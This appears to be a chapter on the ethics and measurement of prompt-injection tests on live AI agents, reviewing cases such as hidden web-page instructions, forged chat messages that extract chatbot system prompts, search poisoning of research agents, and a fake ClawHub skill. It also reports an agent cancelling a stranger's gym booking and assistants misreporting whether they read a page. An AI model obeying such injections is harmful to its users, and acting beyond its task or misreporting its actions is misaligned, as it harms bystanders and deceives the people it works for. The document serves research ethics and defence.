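For the 2025 conference, USENIX wanted authors who had broken a company's terms of service to justify this in the paper. The 2026 guidelines require authors to have at least assessed the risks and concluded that breaking the terms was appropriate in their circumstances, but allow them to leave out some or all of the details. USENIX doesn't give a reason, though a written admission could help the company take legal action. It also considers breaking the terms a matter of the research team's welfare, and wants the most junior members to be free to make their own decisions. This is sensible,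 since a doctoral student who runs the attacks from their own account may lose it.

USENIX does not prohibit live experiments without consent, but it says that the most ethical path is sometimes not to do the research. It also says that researchers act unethically if they foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then write advice on how others might avoid it.

USENIX's latest *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), in a version dated July 7, relaxes the paperwork for the 2027 conference by making the ethics appendix optional but "strongly encouraged". Reviewers will still judge the ethics of every paper and may reject one on those grounds. USENIX refers authors to its 2026 policy for guidance, so that policy's rules on live systems remain the reference. ACM CCS also adopted the 2026 policy for its 2026 conference.

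USENIX expects papers using established methods to need little ethical analysis, and wants to save the effort for new or serious risks. It had mixed results when it made an ethics section compulsory for 2025. Many authors were unprepared, and Hantke and colleagues report a rejection rate of over 20% in the first cycle, primarily because of missing ethics sections. Several of the 20 researchers they interviewed warned that too many rules would encourage mere compliance, such as asking a language model to write the section.

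Making the appendix optional will probably do little harm for a paper on encryption. Tests of live AI agents worry me more. Prompt injection is now familiar enough for authors to think of it as an established method, while every tool the vendor adds increases the number of people an agent can reach.

### How often papers discuss consent

Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024, before any of the conferences required a discussion of ethics. They found at least some discussion of ethics in 315 papers, 270 of which had a dedicated section. Only 36 papers named the Menlo Report, although 251 contained reasoning that matched one of its principles.

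| What the paper discussed | Papers, out of 1,154 |
|---|---|
| Disclosing vulnerabilities | 257 |
| Balancing or reducing risks | 159 |
| Confidentiality | 110 |
| Informed consent | 89 |
| Compliance with laws | 56 |
| Fairness and equity | 18 |
| Protection of vulnerable people | 11 |

The team classed 116 of the papers as research involving human subjects, and 64 of these mentioned informed consent. About 25 of the other 1,038 papers did. Many of those papers contain proofs or new designs and affected nobody, so leaving consent out was often reasonable. Still, the figures suggest that security researchers associate consent with surveys and interviews, and seldom raise it when they experiment on systems that other people use. The count can't show what authors considered but left out, and it may have missed discussions in unusual wording.

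The team also interviewed 24 security researchers, for 48 minutes on average. Most found ethics hard to define and described it as balancing potential harm against potential benefit. One thought it might even be unethical to avoid a small harm that would lead to a lot of good. The interviewees had all agreed to talk about ethics, so they probably care about it more than most of their colleagues do. If even they reason mainly from consequences, people who object that nobody asked for their consent are the most likely to lose out.

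### Hidden instructions on a personal website

In April 2026 the software researcher Martin Monperrus ran a small test of agents that visited his own website. Pages on the site carried one of three instructions, chosen at random, in white text one pixel high that a human reader would not see (Monperrus, 2026, *Prompt Injection Experiment*). An agent that followed the instruction would contact a logging address, report a code identifying the instruction, and give its own name.

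Over 11 days the log recorded 48 requests from outside. Eleven included the code, but none of those included a real name. Four of the eleven came from GPTBot, a crawler that collects web pages for OpenAI, and three from the crawler of the Chinese search company Baidu. Monperrus counts these as partial successes. They may not be, because a crawler that visits every address on a page could send the same code without any model having read the instruction. GPTBot left the name blank or sent back the unfilled placeholder, which fits that explanation.

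The website's owner had consented, but the companies that run the crawlers had not, nor had anyone whose agent visited the site.

There is a decent argument that researchers who put test instructions on their own websites don't need permission from the companies whose AI agents read them. Nobody has to send an agent to a stranger's website, and a site's owner can generally write what they like on it. Crawler companies copy pages without asking each owner, so they are poorly placed to insist that owners ask them before writing instructions for their software. Some site owners already write instructions to deter AI agents, and Google found one page that tried to lure them to a second page that never finishes loading. Companies that send software onto the open web know that it will encounter pages like these.

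The argument is much weaker for an individual user. Someone who asks an agent to summarize a researcher's publications has agreed to receive what the page contains, but not to let the researcher use their agent. Often they didn't choose the page either, because the agent picked it from search results. The text was also hidden from human readers, so it is hard to claim that a visitor knew about it. Even a user who knows that some pages contain injections hasn't consented to them.

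Visiting a page may imply something like consent when the visitor is a company's crawler, but not when it is a person's agent. A researcher can't know in advance which will visit. Most of the identifiable visitors in this log were crawlers, but one visitor that returned a code identified itself as Firefox, an ordinary web browser, and the log doesn't show who or what was using it.

The experiment is easier to defend on its consequences. It asked an agent only for its own name, so a user whose agent obeyed would have lost almost nothing. Asking for the user's name would have needed a much stronger justification. An unknown third party still reported the hidden text to the site's hosting company as a policy violation, and the experiment then ended, against Monperrus's wishes. The hosting company's servers delivered every copy of the page, but the company is easy to overlook because it neither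 wrote the page nor read it.

### Chatbots on other people's websites

In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 ready-made plugins that small businesses use to add chatbots to their websites, and found them on more than 10,000 sites. Each chatbot involves the business that installed the plugin, the company that made it, another company that supplies the language model, and the customers who use the chatbot.

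The team first tested the plugins on its own site, which needed nobody's consent because no outside business or customer was involved. Eight plugins had a serious flaw. With each new message, the visitor's browser also sent back the earlier conversation, and the plugin did not check whether anyone had altered it. An attacker could therefore insert forged messages that the model would treat as coming from the chatbot itself or, with seven of the eight, from the site's owner.

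The researchers then studied real websites that used the most popular plugin. They picked 100 online shops at random and found 36 that displayed customer reviews on their product pages. They asked each of the 36 shops' chatbots up to five questions, such as why a certain customer had complained about a product. Thirteen chatbots gave details from the reviews, so an attacker could probably plant an injection by posting a review. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not post any reviews themselves.

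In a larger study, they tried to make the chatbots on 300 randomly chosen sites reveal their normally confidential standing instructions. Asking worked 1% of the time. Inserting a forged message raised this to 55% or 56%, depending on the supposed sender. In total, the team obtained instructions from 219 chatbots.

The paper does not describe asking the site owners beforehand. Instead, the team let them opt out. Each request carried contact details, and the address it came from led to a web page that explained the research and how to refuse. The team kept the data to itself, used only temporary sessions and changed nothing on the sites except to add entries to the plugins' logs. It chose this plugin partly because the maker ran a bug bounty program, and it reported the flaw through that program.

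An opt-out protects people only if they notice it. With this type of plugin, the visitor's browser talks to the plugin company's servers, so the contact details in the chat requests probably went to the company, not the shop. The owner's dashboard didn't show forged messages. A shopkeeper who looked at the log would have seen a short, odd conversation with no sign of who was behind it. The plugin maker's bug bounty doesn't replace the businesses' consent either, because the instructions belonged to the businesses that wrote them.

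The businesses arguably consented to the questions about reviews by putting a chatbot on a public page. A shop that offers a public chat window expects strangers to type strange things into it, and a real customer might well ask why others had complained. Five questions also put almost no burden on the business.

Forging messages is different because the chat window doesn't let anyone do it. The researchers had to bypass the window and alter what the browser sent. Of the instructions they obtained, 97% required the chatbot to turn away questions outside its purpose, which suggests that the owners didn't want it used for other things. But 76% of the instructions were minor variations on stock templates, so many owners may never have thought about the matter.

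The templates support another defense of the study, which is that most owners lost nothing sensitive. The team also published no one's secrets, and the plugin's maker fixed the flaw for thousands of sites. A critic can reply that the team couldn't have known how harmless the instructions were until it had taken them. The team had also already proved the flaw on its own site, and needed the real instructions only to make its later laboratory experiments realistic. It could have asked a sample of owners to share theirs, but fewer would have answered, and probably the more careful ones, so the sample would have been worse. Whether that justifies going ahead without asking is the kind of judgment that USENIX wants authors to explain. The team could have told the 219 owners afterwards without harming the study.

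Kaya and colleagues did not test the custom tools that 42 of the chatbots had, because probing them on live sites could have triggered real actions. These tools were apparently for jobs such as looking up orders or recovering passwords, and the team expected them to be at least as vulnerable as the standard tools it tested in the laboratory. With permission from even a few of the 42 website owners, and test orders in place of real customers' data, the team could have tested that expectation.

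## Harm to real users and how a test can avoid it

A test harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it, for example with less money, time, privacy or safety. Harm is separate from consent. Kaya and colleagues extracted instructions from shops' chatbots without asking any of the shops for permission, yet most of the owners probably lost nothing. A friend who offers a mailbox for a realistic test has agreed to it, but is still harmed if the agent deletes a year of invoices, so the researcher should make a backup first.

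A test can also be reckless without harming anyone. Suppose a researcher plants a working injection on a busy page and by luck no agent reads it that week. The researcher still put every visitor at risk. Tests therefore have to be judged by what the researcher could have foreseen, as well as by what happened.

### How tests do damage

A successful attack often exposes data. When an injection makes an agent forward somebody's mail, the researcher receives a copy. The agent's vendor may also have a copy in its logs, as may any outside service the researcher used to record the attack. Deleting the researcher's copy doesn't delete the others.

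Confirming a flaw can also expose data. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogs attacks on AI systems, describes a researcher who found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The researcher could reach the passwords and keys for connected applications and give an agent commands. Counting open panels from outside does little harm, but opening a stranger's configuration file to confirm the flaw means reading their passwords. The researcher could confirm the flaw equally well on their own installation.

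Agents also take actions that affect other people. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenClaw agent that discovered it could cancel other people's reservations on an Australian gym's booking site. The agent tested this flaw on a real booking, and the person at the top of the waitlist lost their place. It then told its user that they had moved up from fourth place to third.

Planted text can do harm after a test ends. A false product review may enter a search index and reach people who never visit the original page. Agents with memory create a similar problem on a smaller scale. According to MITRE, OpenClaw stores web page text, user commands and add-on output in the same way, without trust levels or an expiry date. An injection from a test on Monday could therefore still influence the agent on Friday, when its owner is using it for something else. If several colleagues share an assistant and its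 memory, the injection may affect all of them.

Tests also use the provider's computing and staff time, which a large company can spare more easily than a volunteer. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw as a hobby, complained publicly about security researchers demanding a bounty when he could "barely buy a Mac Mini" with sponsors' money.

Finally, other people may reuse the attack once they learn of it. Care during the test cannot prevent this, so the risk depends on what the researcher publishes and when.

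### Where researchers have drawn the line

Deep-research agents run many web searches and write a report with citations. They often rely on pages that anyone can add to, such as Reddit threads. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, asked whether a short comment on one such page could change what the agents recommend. The team ruled out the most direct test, posting a comment and waiting for search engines to pick it up, because they considered it ethically unacceptable to pollute public information.

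Instead, they placed a program between the agent and the search service. The agent sent real queries and received real results. Whenever the results included a chosen page, the program added about 13 words to that page's summary, promoting something invented, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin. The program did nothing if the search didn't return the page, so the attack still depended on the agent finding the page by itself.

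The team tried this on three open-source agents, with questions drawn from a set of 176. The altered page came up in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent, and the invented name appeared in 22% to 37% of the reports. Another experiment used 460 questions adapted from online supplement forums, and many of the questions were about substances without regulatory approval. The agent's reports named a nonexistent compound 46 times. If the team had posted the text on a real forum, some of the people misled might have tried to buy and take whatever a seller offered under that name.

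This choice left the commercial products untested. OpenAI's and Google's research agents search from the companies' own servers, where an outsider can't insert anything, so Zhang and colleagues could only count the sources those agents cited. User-written pages made up 623 of the Google agent's 5,157 citations, but only three of the OpenAI agent's 748. OpenAI's product may be a much harder target, although an agent can be influenced by pages it doesn't cite. The simulation also left out moderators, who might have deleted the comment within an hour, and the delay before a search engine indexes a change. The three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, but the team could have used a newer one without ethical difficulty.

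In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stayed further from the live web by attacking research agents that they ran on their own machines, and no commercial product. For each of 25 questions, they wrote five false documents that supported one another, mixed them with real pages from a search service, and ranked the mixture with a formula. On the team's weighted scale, 26.4% of the resulting reports' content matched the planted story. They call this an upper bound for an attack through the web, because the formula ignores factors in real search results such as a site's reputation and spam filtering. Zhang and colleagues largely avoided this problem by altering only pages that a real search engine had already returned, so their figures are better evidence of how often an agent would encounter the planted text if it stayed online.

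Working on local copies also has a scientific advantage. The agent that Pan and colleagues mainly studied begins by dividing a question into smaller ones. They took the list of questions from runs with one false document, kept it fixed, and supplied all five false documents. The score stayed at 14.1%. When they used the list from runs with five false documents but supplied only one, the score rose to 22.8%. So most of the damage came from false documents changing what the agent looked up. An outsider could not have learned this from a commercial product, because the vendor doesn't let customers replace the agent's list of questions partway through a run.

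Other researchers have tested live products without involving strangers. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, studied injections that lie dormant until the user says something ordinary, such as "thanks". They tested eight coding tools, including OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, as well as Google Assistant. They created the accounts themselves, planted invented secrets, and hid the injection in a file in a repository they controlled. In each trial, the researcher playing the user asked the agent to read the repository and then sent a harmless follow-up containing the trigger. With the coding tools, an attack counted as successful if the invented secret reached the team's own server.

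The delayed injections succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials, depending on the product, while direct orders with the same goals succeeded in at most 3%. Unlike the two simulations, this test ran against whatever defenses the vendors had installed, and the only data it leaked was fake. Its roughly 540 trials still used the vendors' computing, though the team reports no disruption to the services.

The drawback was that the researchers played the victim. They directed the agent to the poisoned file and typed the trigger themselves, so the percentages apply only to cases where a user has done both and don't measure how many users would. Several of the products also ran on cheaper models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and results may differ for customers who pay for a stronger model.

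### The ClawHub test

Jamieson O'Reilly, the founder of the security firm Dvuln, tested an attack on ClawHub by letting strangers run it. ClawHub is a marketplace where OpenClaw users share "skills", which are packages of instructions for an agent on how to do a task, such as shopping on Amazon. In January 2026, O'Reilly uploaded a skill called "What Would Elon Do", which promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. He described the test in posts on X and in interviews, including one for 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*.

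O'Reilly first made the skill look popular. He explained in The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot* that the marketplace never checked whether the same person was downloading a skill repeatedly, so he ran a download request in a loop until the counter passed 4,000. The skill went to the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries then downloaded it. MITRE, which dates the test to January 26, reports over 4,000 downloads in an hour, but that is the faked count, and only 16 people reportedly ran the skill.

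*Supply Chain Compromise via Poisoned ClawdBot Skill*, a case study from MITRE's catalog, describes what happened on users' computers. When a user asked what Elon would do, the agent read the skill's files, one of which told it to run a command. The agent asked the user for permission. O'Reilly had registered a domain easily mistaken for the marketplace's own, and the user clicked to confirm. The command contacted O'Reilly's server and showed the user a warning about skills. According to 404 Media, the warning read, "YOU JUST GOT PWNED (harmlessly.)"

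By these accounts the skill took no files or passwords. But contacting a server reveals an internet address and a time, and O'Reilly presumably used the addresses to tell which countries the users were in. The agent that ran the skill was Claude Code according to the case study, but Moltbot, as OpenClaw was briefly called, according to 404 Media.

Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the same skill was a trojan that stole login keys, cryptocurrency keys and browser cookies and caused real losses. This contradicts both O'Reilly's account and the case study. Coinlive also mentions a manipulated download ranking, so its report may be a garbled account of the test, or someone may have uploaded a real trojan under the same name. O'Reilly's version is better supported, but the confusion is a drawback of running a test that looks like a crime.

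There is a serious argument for O'Reilly's test. He wanted to show that people trust download counts and click through permission requests, and a researcher can't show that by playing the victim himself. He argues that agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading, which would make approval prompts a much weaker defense than vendors suppose. The danger was also immediate, since OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills target OpenClaw users* dates the first real malicious skills it found to January 27, the day after the test. People who ran O'Reilly's skill got a warning and may have been more careful afterward. According to The Stack, he ended the experiment himself, and he told 404 Media that he had sent fixes to the project and that Steinberger had been cooperative.

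But the people who ran the skill had not agreed to any of this, and Steinberger's cooperation could not replace his users' consent. O'Reilly had misled them about the skill's popularity, its purpose and the address it contacted. The command ran on their own computers, where this kind of agent often has complete control. He knew the command was harmless, but he couldn't know whose computers it would run on. If one belonged to a company, its security staff might have seen an unknown command contacting a lookalike domain, and would have had to treat it as a break-in.

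Most of what O'Reilly demonstrated also required no victims. He could have shown the flaw in the counter with a skill that did nothing, and run the hidden command on his own machine. Koi's *ClawHavoc* showed how dangerous the marketplace was by inspecting all 2,857 skills already on it, 341 of which were malicious. Only the claim about users' behavior needed users, and the test gave weak evidence even for that. Sixteen people confirmed the command, but the number who saw the request and refused is unknown, so the test doesn't show whether careless clicking is common.

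The test's effects are harder to judge. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that ClawHub began scanning skills automatically in response to findings published in February about malicious campaigns. O'Reilly's publicity may have encouraged some of that research, since OpenSourceMalware mentions him when explaining why it looked at the marketplace. The publicity could also have given attackers ideas, but one day is very little time to copy him, so the date of the first malicious skills is poor evidence that it did.

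O'Reilly chose a mild payload and immediately told people what had happened to them, and other testers should do the same. The harm was probably small, but I don't think that justifies the test as he ran it. He could have made nearly all of his case without involving strangers, and could have asked volunteers to help with the rest.

### A low-harm test of the browser agent

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a browser agent, sent to buy a kettle, will forward its user's mail to an attacker after reading a prompt injection in a product review. The researcher has tried many versions of the injection on a replica and picked a few to test on the live product. The vendor's terms permit the test, or the researcher can defend breaking them.

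The researcher opens a new account with the agent and a new mailbox, and uses a separate browser profile that is logged in to nothing else and contains no working payment card. The only contact in the address book is a second mailbox owned by the researcher. These precautions limit the damage if the agent does something unexpected, which is more likely than usual in a test designed to make it misbehave.

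The researcher fills the mailbox with a few dozen invented messages worth stealing, including some password resets and a bank notice, and uses no real person's name, address or account number. Each message contains its own random string, disguised as an order or reference number, so the researcher can tell which message leaked, and in which trial, if the string turns up at the second mailbox. A string that turns up anywhere else shows that something has gone wrong. Writing "TEST" on every message would be clearer to a person who came across one, but the model might behave differently after reading the label. The researcher can instead put the explanation and contact details on the front page of the test website, where a worried security analyst would probably look.

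The kettle shop on that website is fake, so no real seller receives an order. The poisoned review sits at a long, random address that no other page links to, with an instruction to search engines not to index it. Crawlers sometimes find such addresses anyway and may ignore the instruction, so the server should show the injection only while a trial is running, and the researcher should check the log for other visitors. Asking the hosting company beforehand is also worthwhile, because a complaint to the host ended Monperrus's experiment.

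The injection should trigger an action that demonstrates the vulnerability without harming anyone. Here, the agent forwards one invented message to the researcher's second mailbox. Because the data is fake, the researcher can safely test the dangerous action. Having the agent open a blank page would be even milder, but a model that does that on request might still refuse to forward a password reset. Szczepaniak and colleagues also tested the dangerous action, using invented secrets. O'Reilly's command was milder, but it ran on other people's computers.

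The researcher sets the number of trials before starting. More trials give a more precise estimate but also raise the chance of an accident. When 43% of 30 trials succeeded, Szczepaniak and colleagues could only place the true rate between 27% and 61%. Halving that range would take about four times as many trials. If one trial in 200 causes an accident that affects an outsider, the chance of at least one accident in *n* independent trials is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is 14% for 30 trials and 92% for 500. Thirty trials are enough to tell an attack that usually works from one that almost never does, so a researcher should run 500 only if the question requires them, and should run most of them on the replica.

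A cap is not enough by itself, because the first trial might be the one that goes wrong. The researcher should also write down what will end the test early:

- the agent contacts anyone other than the researcher;
- real personal data appears anywhere in the test;
- the agent takes an action the researcher hadn't planned for and can't explain;
- the vendor asks the researcher to stop, or the service starts to slow down.

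These rules work only if somebody is watching, so trials should run one at a time rather than in an overnight batch, with a person ready to disconnect the agent. Trials stopped for safety still belong in the published results, because leaving them out would make the attack look more predictable and the test look safer than they were.

To clean up, the researcher deletes the web page, clears the agent's history and memory, disconnects it from the mailbox, and removes the fake shop. Then they start a new session and ask the agent about the kettle and the invented bank notice. If its answers contain details from the test, some of the test data is still stored. This check is also useful between trials, because an injection left in memory could be the reason the next one succeeds. The researcher can't delete the vendor's own logs, but can tell the vendor which accounts to ignore.

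If the test affects somebody, the researcher should tell them quickly what happened, what data was involved, and whether they need to do anything. It helps to draft this message before the first trial. If the researcher can't work out who would receive it or how to reach them, that is a good reason to change the design. This is usually a problem with a public injection, because a server log records IP addresses, not the names of the people whose agents visited.

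### What the low-harm test can't measure

If the agent forwards the message in 20 of 30 trials, the researcher has learned only how often it does so after opening the poisoned review. To estimate the danger to customers, the researcher also needs to know how many customers' agents open such pages. That depends on how search engines rank the page, how quickly a moderator removes the review, and what people ask their agents to buy. Researchers can study some of this by counting injections already on the web, or by altering search results privately as Zhang and colleagues did, but combining those figures with the trial result requires assumptions that nobody has tested on the whole product.

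The test also gives little evidence of whether users would notice the attack, because the researcher knows it is coming and clicks "approve" or "refuse" according to the plan. Volunteers would provide better evidence. They could use test accounts on borrowed computers, agree to a study of shopping agents in which some details are withheld, and get a full explanation afterwards. They might take more risks than usual because the money isn't theirs, or fewer because they know somebody is observing them. Even so, the result would include the people who refused, unlike O'Reilly's.

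A mailbox with a few dozen invented messages is a poor imitation of one that somebody has used for ten years, which contains more that could confuse the agent and far more for an attacker to steal. The vendor's fraud systems may also check new accounts more closely, in which case the test would make the product look safer than it is for an established customer.

Outside researchers can safely test very little about attacks that spread from one person to another. Greshake and colleagues' worm moved between mail assistants in a replica, and a researcher could repeat that on a live service with ten accounts of their own. But this wouldn't show how fast the worm would spread through a real company, where people have different contacts and settings, and some would delete the message. The vendor has records that could help estimate that speed and how many customers' agents have already been exposed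 to an injection, but outsiders have no safe way to collect them.

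## Measuring one component and measuring the whole attack

Attack success rate is the share of trials in which an attack reaches a stated goal. Suppose a researcher sends a browser agent to shop for a kettle 30 times, with a poisoned review on one shop's page. The agent opens the review in 25 trials and tries to forward a message from the mailbox in 20 of those, and the message arrives in 16. If the message has to arrive for the attack to count as a success, the rate is 16 out of 30, or 53%. If the agent only has to try to forward it, the rate is 67%, or 80% if the five trials in which it never opened the review are left out. All three figures are correct, so a reader needs to know the goal and which trials were counted.

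The choice of goal greatly affects published rates. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested eight models on imitations of workplace services such as Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. It counts partial successes, in which the attack had some effect but missed part of its goal, such as by sending data to the wrong destination. In one set of runs, the attack success rate for GPT-5.4-mini was 85.7% with partial successes and 61.7% without them.

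When the attacking model fails to produce an attack, researchers must decide whether to count that attempt in the success rate's denominator. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) used one AI model to attack three others in conversations of up to ten turns. The attacking model refused to write an attack three times, always in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those turns did not test Gemini, but they counted toward the ten-turn limit and made it look more resistant. Dingeto and Leeney had a similar problem in up to 14 of their 215 scenarios per model. One passage of their paper leaves these scenarios out of the denominator, and another counts them as failed attacks.

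A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent couldn't do what the attacker wanted. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used AgentDojo, a simulated office with mail, banking, travel and chat tools. Of two similarly small models, Gemma3-4B resisted more attacks than Qwen3-4B but was worse at ordinary tasks. Some of its apparent resistance may be incompetence, and a more capable replacement could be easier to attack. AgentDojo includes a check for this, which gives the agent the attacker's task as a user's request and tests whether the agent can complete it.

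### From planted text to completed action

An indirect injection has to get through several stages. In a simple product, the agent retrieves the planted content, the content passes a filter, the model changes its choice, and the action completes. The probability of the whole attack is:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(passes filter | retrieved) × P(choice changes | retrieved, passed) × P(action completes | retrieved, passed, choice changed)

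The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor covers only the cases that got through the earlier stages. Suppose the kettle agent opens the poisoned page on 50% of shopping trips. The filter passes the text in 80% of those cases, the model tries to forward the mail in 60% of the cases that remain, and the user approves half of those attempts. The attack succeeds on 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 12% of trips. If the user has already opened the page and asks for a summary, the first factor is 1. A second filter on the model's output would add another factor.

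In *Voluntary Servitude* (2026), Zendel, Levy and colleagues measured several of these stages. They planted reviews promoting a fictitious company on pages about ten kinds of travel service, then asked a range of models 50 questions about each service. An attack succeeded if the model named the fictitious company as its main or only recommendation.

When the models were given the planted reviews directly, with no filter, the attack succeeded 60.4% of the time on average. Without planted reviews, the models recommended the company 0.7% of the time, and ordinary praise raised that to only 6.8%, so the content of the attack reviews explains most of the effect. The success rate differed widely between models. In the main runs, it was 22.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 86.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It also depended on which services were tested, since Haiku's rate was 52.7% in a smaller experiment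 on three of the ten services.

The team then ran the planted reviews through Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, which let 78% of them through. Multiplying 60.4% by 78% gives 47.1%, the team's estimate of how often the attack would succeed against a product that uses the filter. A more conventional injection succeeded slightly more often against the models (66.0%), but the filter let only 16% of those injections through, for an estimate of 10.6%. A researcher who tested only the models would have wrongly ranked the conventional injection as the more effective attack on any product that uses this filter.

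In a separate experiment, a search program had to find the planted reviews before the model could use them. For two of the services, the program chose from nine or ten pages, two of which contained planted reviews, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite answered from whatever the program returned. The team compared two search programs, one that matches keywords and one that uses numerical representations of meaning.

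| Search method | Pages returned | Found a poisoned page | Success once found | Success over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 1 | 59% | 61.8% | 30% |
| Keywords | 3 | 89% | 66.0% | 57% |
| Keywords | 5 | 98% | 51.4% | 50% |
| Meaning | 1 | 1% | not measured | 1% |
| Meaning | 3 | 5% | 20.0% | 1% |
| Meaning | 5 | 70% | 49.0% | 31% |

The model was the same throughout, so the range from 1% to 57% comes from the search method and the number of pages. When the team put a poisoned page directly in front of the model, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. The stages also affect one another. Returning five pages instead of three made keyword search more likely to find a poisoned page but lowered the attack's overall success rate, probably because the extra clean pages diluted the planted reviews.

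The 60.4% figure applies once the text has reached the model, as when an AI browser reads a page its user has open. The 47.1% figure adds a filter but still assumes that the page has been found. The range of 1% to 57% includes the search but no filter. Nobody measured search and filter together, and multiplying 57% by 78% would not give a sound estimate, because the 57% comes from one model's results on two services and the 78% is a pass rate for reviews of all ten.

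Zendel and colleagues tested the attack only as far as the recommendation, although they call their search results "end-to-end". No agent booked a tour, so the probability that an agent would complete the booking is still unknown.

### Why multiplying averages can mislead

The formula is exact only if every factor comes from the same attacks under the same conditions. Researchers often have weaker data, such as an average pass rate for the filter and an average success rate for the model.

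In an invented set of 100 attack texts, the filter passes 50, which succeed 20% of the time, and blocks 50 that would have succeeded every time. Without the filter, the whole set would succeed 60% of the time. Multiplying that by the filter's 50% pass rate gives an estimated success rate of 30%. The true rate in the real product is 10%, because only the 50 weaker texts get past the filter and 10 of them succeed.

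If the filter had blocked the weak texts and passed the strong ones, the averages would have been the same, but the true rate would have been 50%. Both situations are plausible, because a filter trained on famous attacks may stop the most effective ones, while a filter that reacts to crude wording may pass attacks written by a skilled person.

The first row of the search results is a real example. Multiplying 59% by 61.8% gives about 36%, but the measured rate was 30%. Each figure is an average over two services, so the gap implies that the search found poisoned pages more often for the service where the model was less likely to follow them.

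The 47.1% estimate also comes from multiplying averages. Both averages come from the same set of reviews, which is better than taking them from different studies, but the true rate still depends on what a product does with flagged reviews. Suppose an attacker plants four reviews on a page, and each has an independent 78% chance of passing the filter. If the product removes only the flagged reviews, at least one gets through 99.8% of the time. In a test on one service and two models, four planted reviews succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 78% for 32 reviews. Losing one or two of the four might therefore make little difference, and the true rate could be close to the unfiltered 60.4%. If the product instead discards the whole page when the filter flags any review, all four have to pass, which happens only 37% of the time.

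A researcher with access to both components can avoid this guesswork by running them together, using the product's actual rule for flagged text, and recording what happens to each attack.

### The case for each kind of test

Component tests are good at finding causes because the researcher can change one thing at a time. Zendel and colleagues kept the pages, questions and model settings the same, but added an instruction telling the model to look for independent support before acting on certain claims in reviews. The attack's success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6% over 450 answers, though the attacker did not know about the instruction and did not try to get around it. An outsider could not run the same experiment on a commercial agent, because they can't edit the company's instructions or be sure nothing else changed between the two halves of the test.

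Component tests are also cheap and safe to run in large numbers, and another team can repeat them as long as the same version of the model remains available.

The argument for product tests is that outsiders don't know all the components. Greshake and colleagues learned that Bing Chat treated typed jailbreaks differently from text on a web page only by trying both on the product. A product test also measures the consequences of an attack. If a model recommends a fake shop, whether the user loses money depends on whether the agent can place the order, whether it asks first and whether the bank blocks the payment.

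Testing a component without the product's defenses overstates the product's risk. In February 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on its own tests of the model. VentureBeat reported the card's results for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Given 200 attempts, attackers got through in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

A component score can also understate the risk. Dingeto and Leeney trained a filter to recognize attacks in the material that an agent's tools return. It caught 99.2% of 133 attacks delivered through four services excluded from its training. In another experiment, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 87.1% of scenarios without the filter and 11.0% with it. If the filter had missed only 0.8% of those attacks, the second rate would have been below 1%. The results don't contradict each other, because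 the experiments used different samples and the second allowed three attempts. But a company that relied on the detection score alone would have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of more than ten.

Products can also be easier to attack than the models inside them. The harness may present planted text more prominently than the researcher did, or keep retrying an action that failed. In Zendel and colleagues' 20-trial tests of four live browser agents, two chose the attacker's company every time. No model reached that rate in the main experiment, though that experiment used a different page.

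### What an outsider can observe

A vendor's engineers can look up whether the filter flagged a page, what text the model received and which actions it proposed. An outsider has to infer this from the little they can see.

Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes a June 2026 test that relied on server logs. The team invented a brand of earbuds and wrote a review page containing a hidden instruction to praise the product and repeat a code. Each assistant got its own copy of the page, with its own code, at a secret address. The team pasted each address into the corresponding assistant's chat window and asked what a buyer should know.

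According to the logs, nine of the twelve assistants fetched the page. Only Mistral's praised the earbuds and repeated the code, so the attack succeeded against one in twelve assistants, or one in nine of those that fetched the page. The rate could also reasonably be given as one in four, because only four assistants are known to have received the hidden instruction: Mistral's, which obeyed it, and Claude, Grok and Kimi, which warned the user about it. The other five that fetched the page may have ignored the instruction, or their harnesses may have removed the hidden text before the model received the page. Nearly all the assistants were run only once, so none of these rates is precise.

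The logs were necessary because several assistants gave false accounts of what they had done. Perplexity's assistant said it could not retrieve the page, but the server had recorded it doing so twice, and its suggested follow-up questions quoted the page. Meta AI wrote a buying guide to the earbuds and Microsoft Copilot recommended a real product with a similar name, though neither had fetched the page. A researcher who relied on the chat windows would have concluded that Perplexity's assistant was never exposed to the injection and that the other two had read it and resisted it.

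A server log entry proves that some program requested the page, but not that a model read it. A product that uses a stored copy may leave no entry. Counting internet addresses can also overstate the number of visitors, since Grok fetched its single page from eight addresses. Giving each assistant a separate page solved that problem.

When an attack is meant to make an agent take an action, the best evidence that it worked is a change in an account the researcher controls, such as a message in the second mailbox or an order in the fake shop's records. The researcher should check the account directly, because an agent may report sending a message that was never sent.

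A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. If no email arrives, a filter may have blocked the page, the model may have ignored the injection, or a final check may have stopped the email. Including an ordinary, visible claim on the page can help narrow this down. Search Engine World included an unsupported claim that the battery fails after three months, and eight assistants repeated it, which is good evidence that at least the visible text had reached the model.

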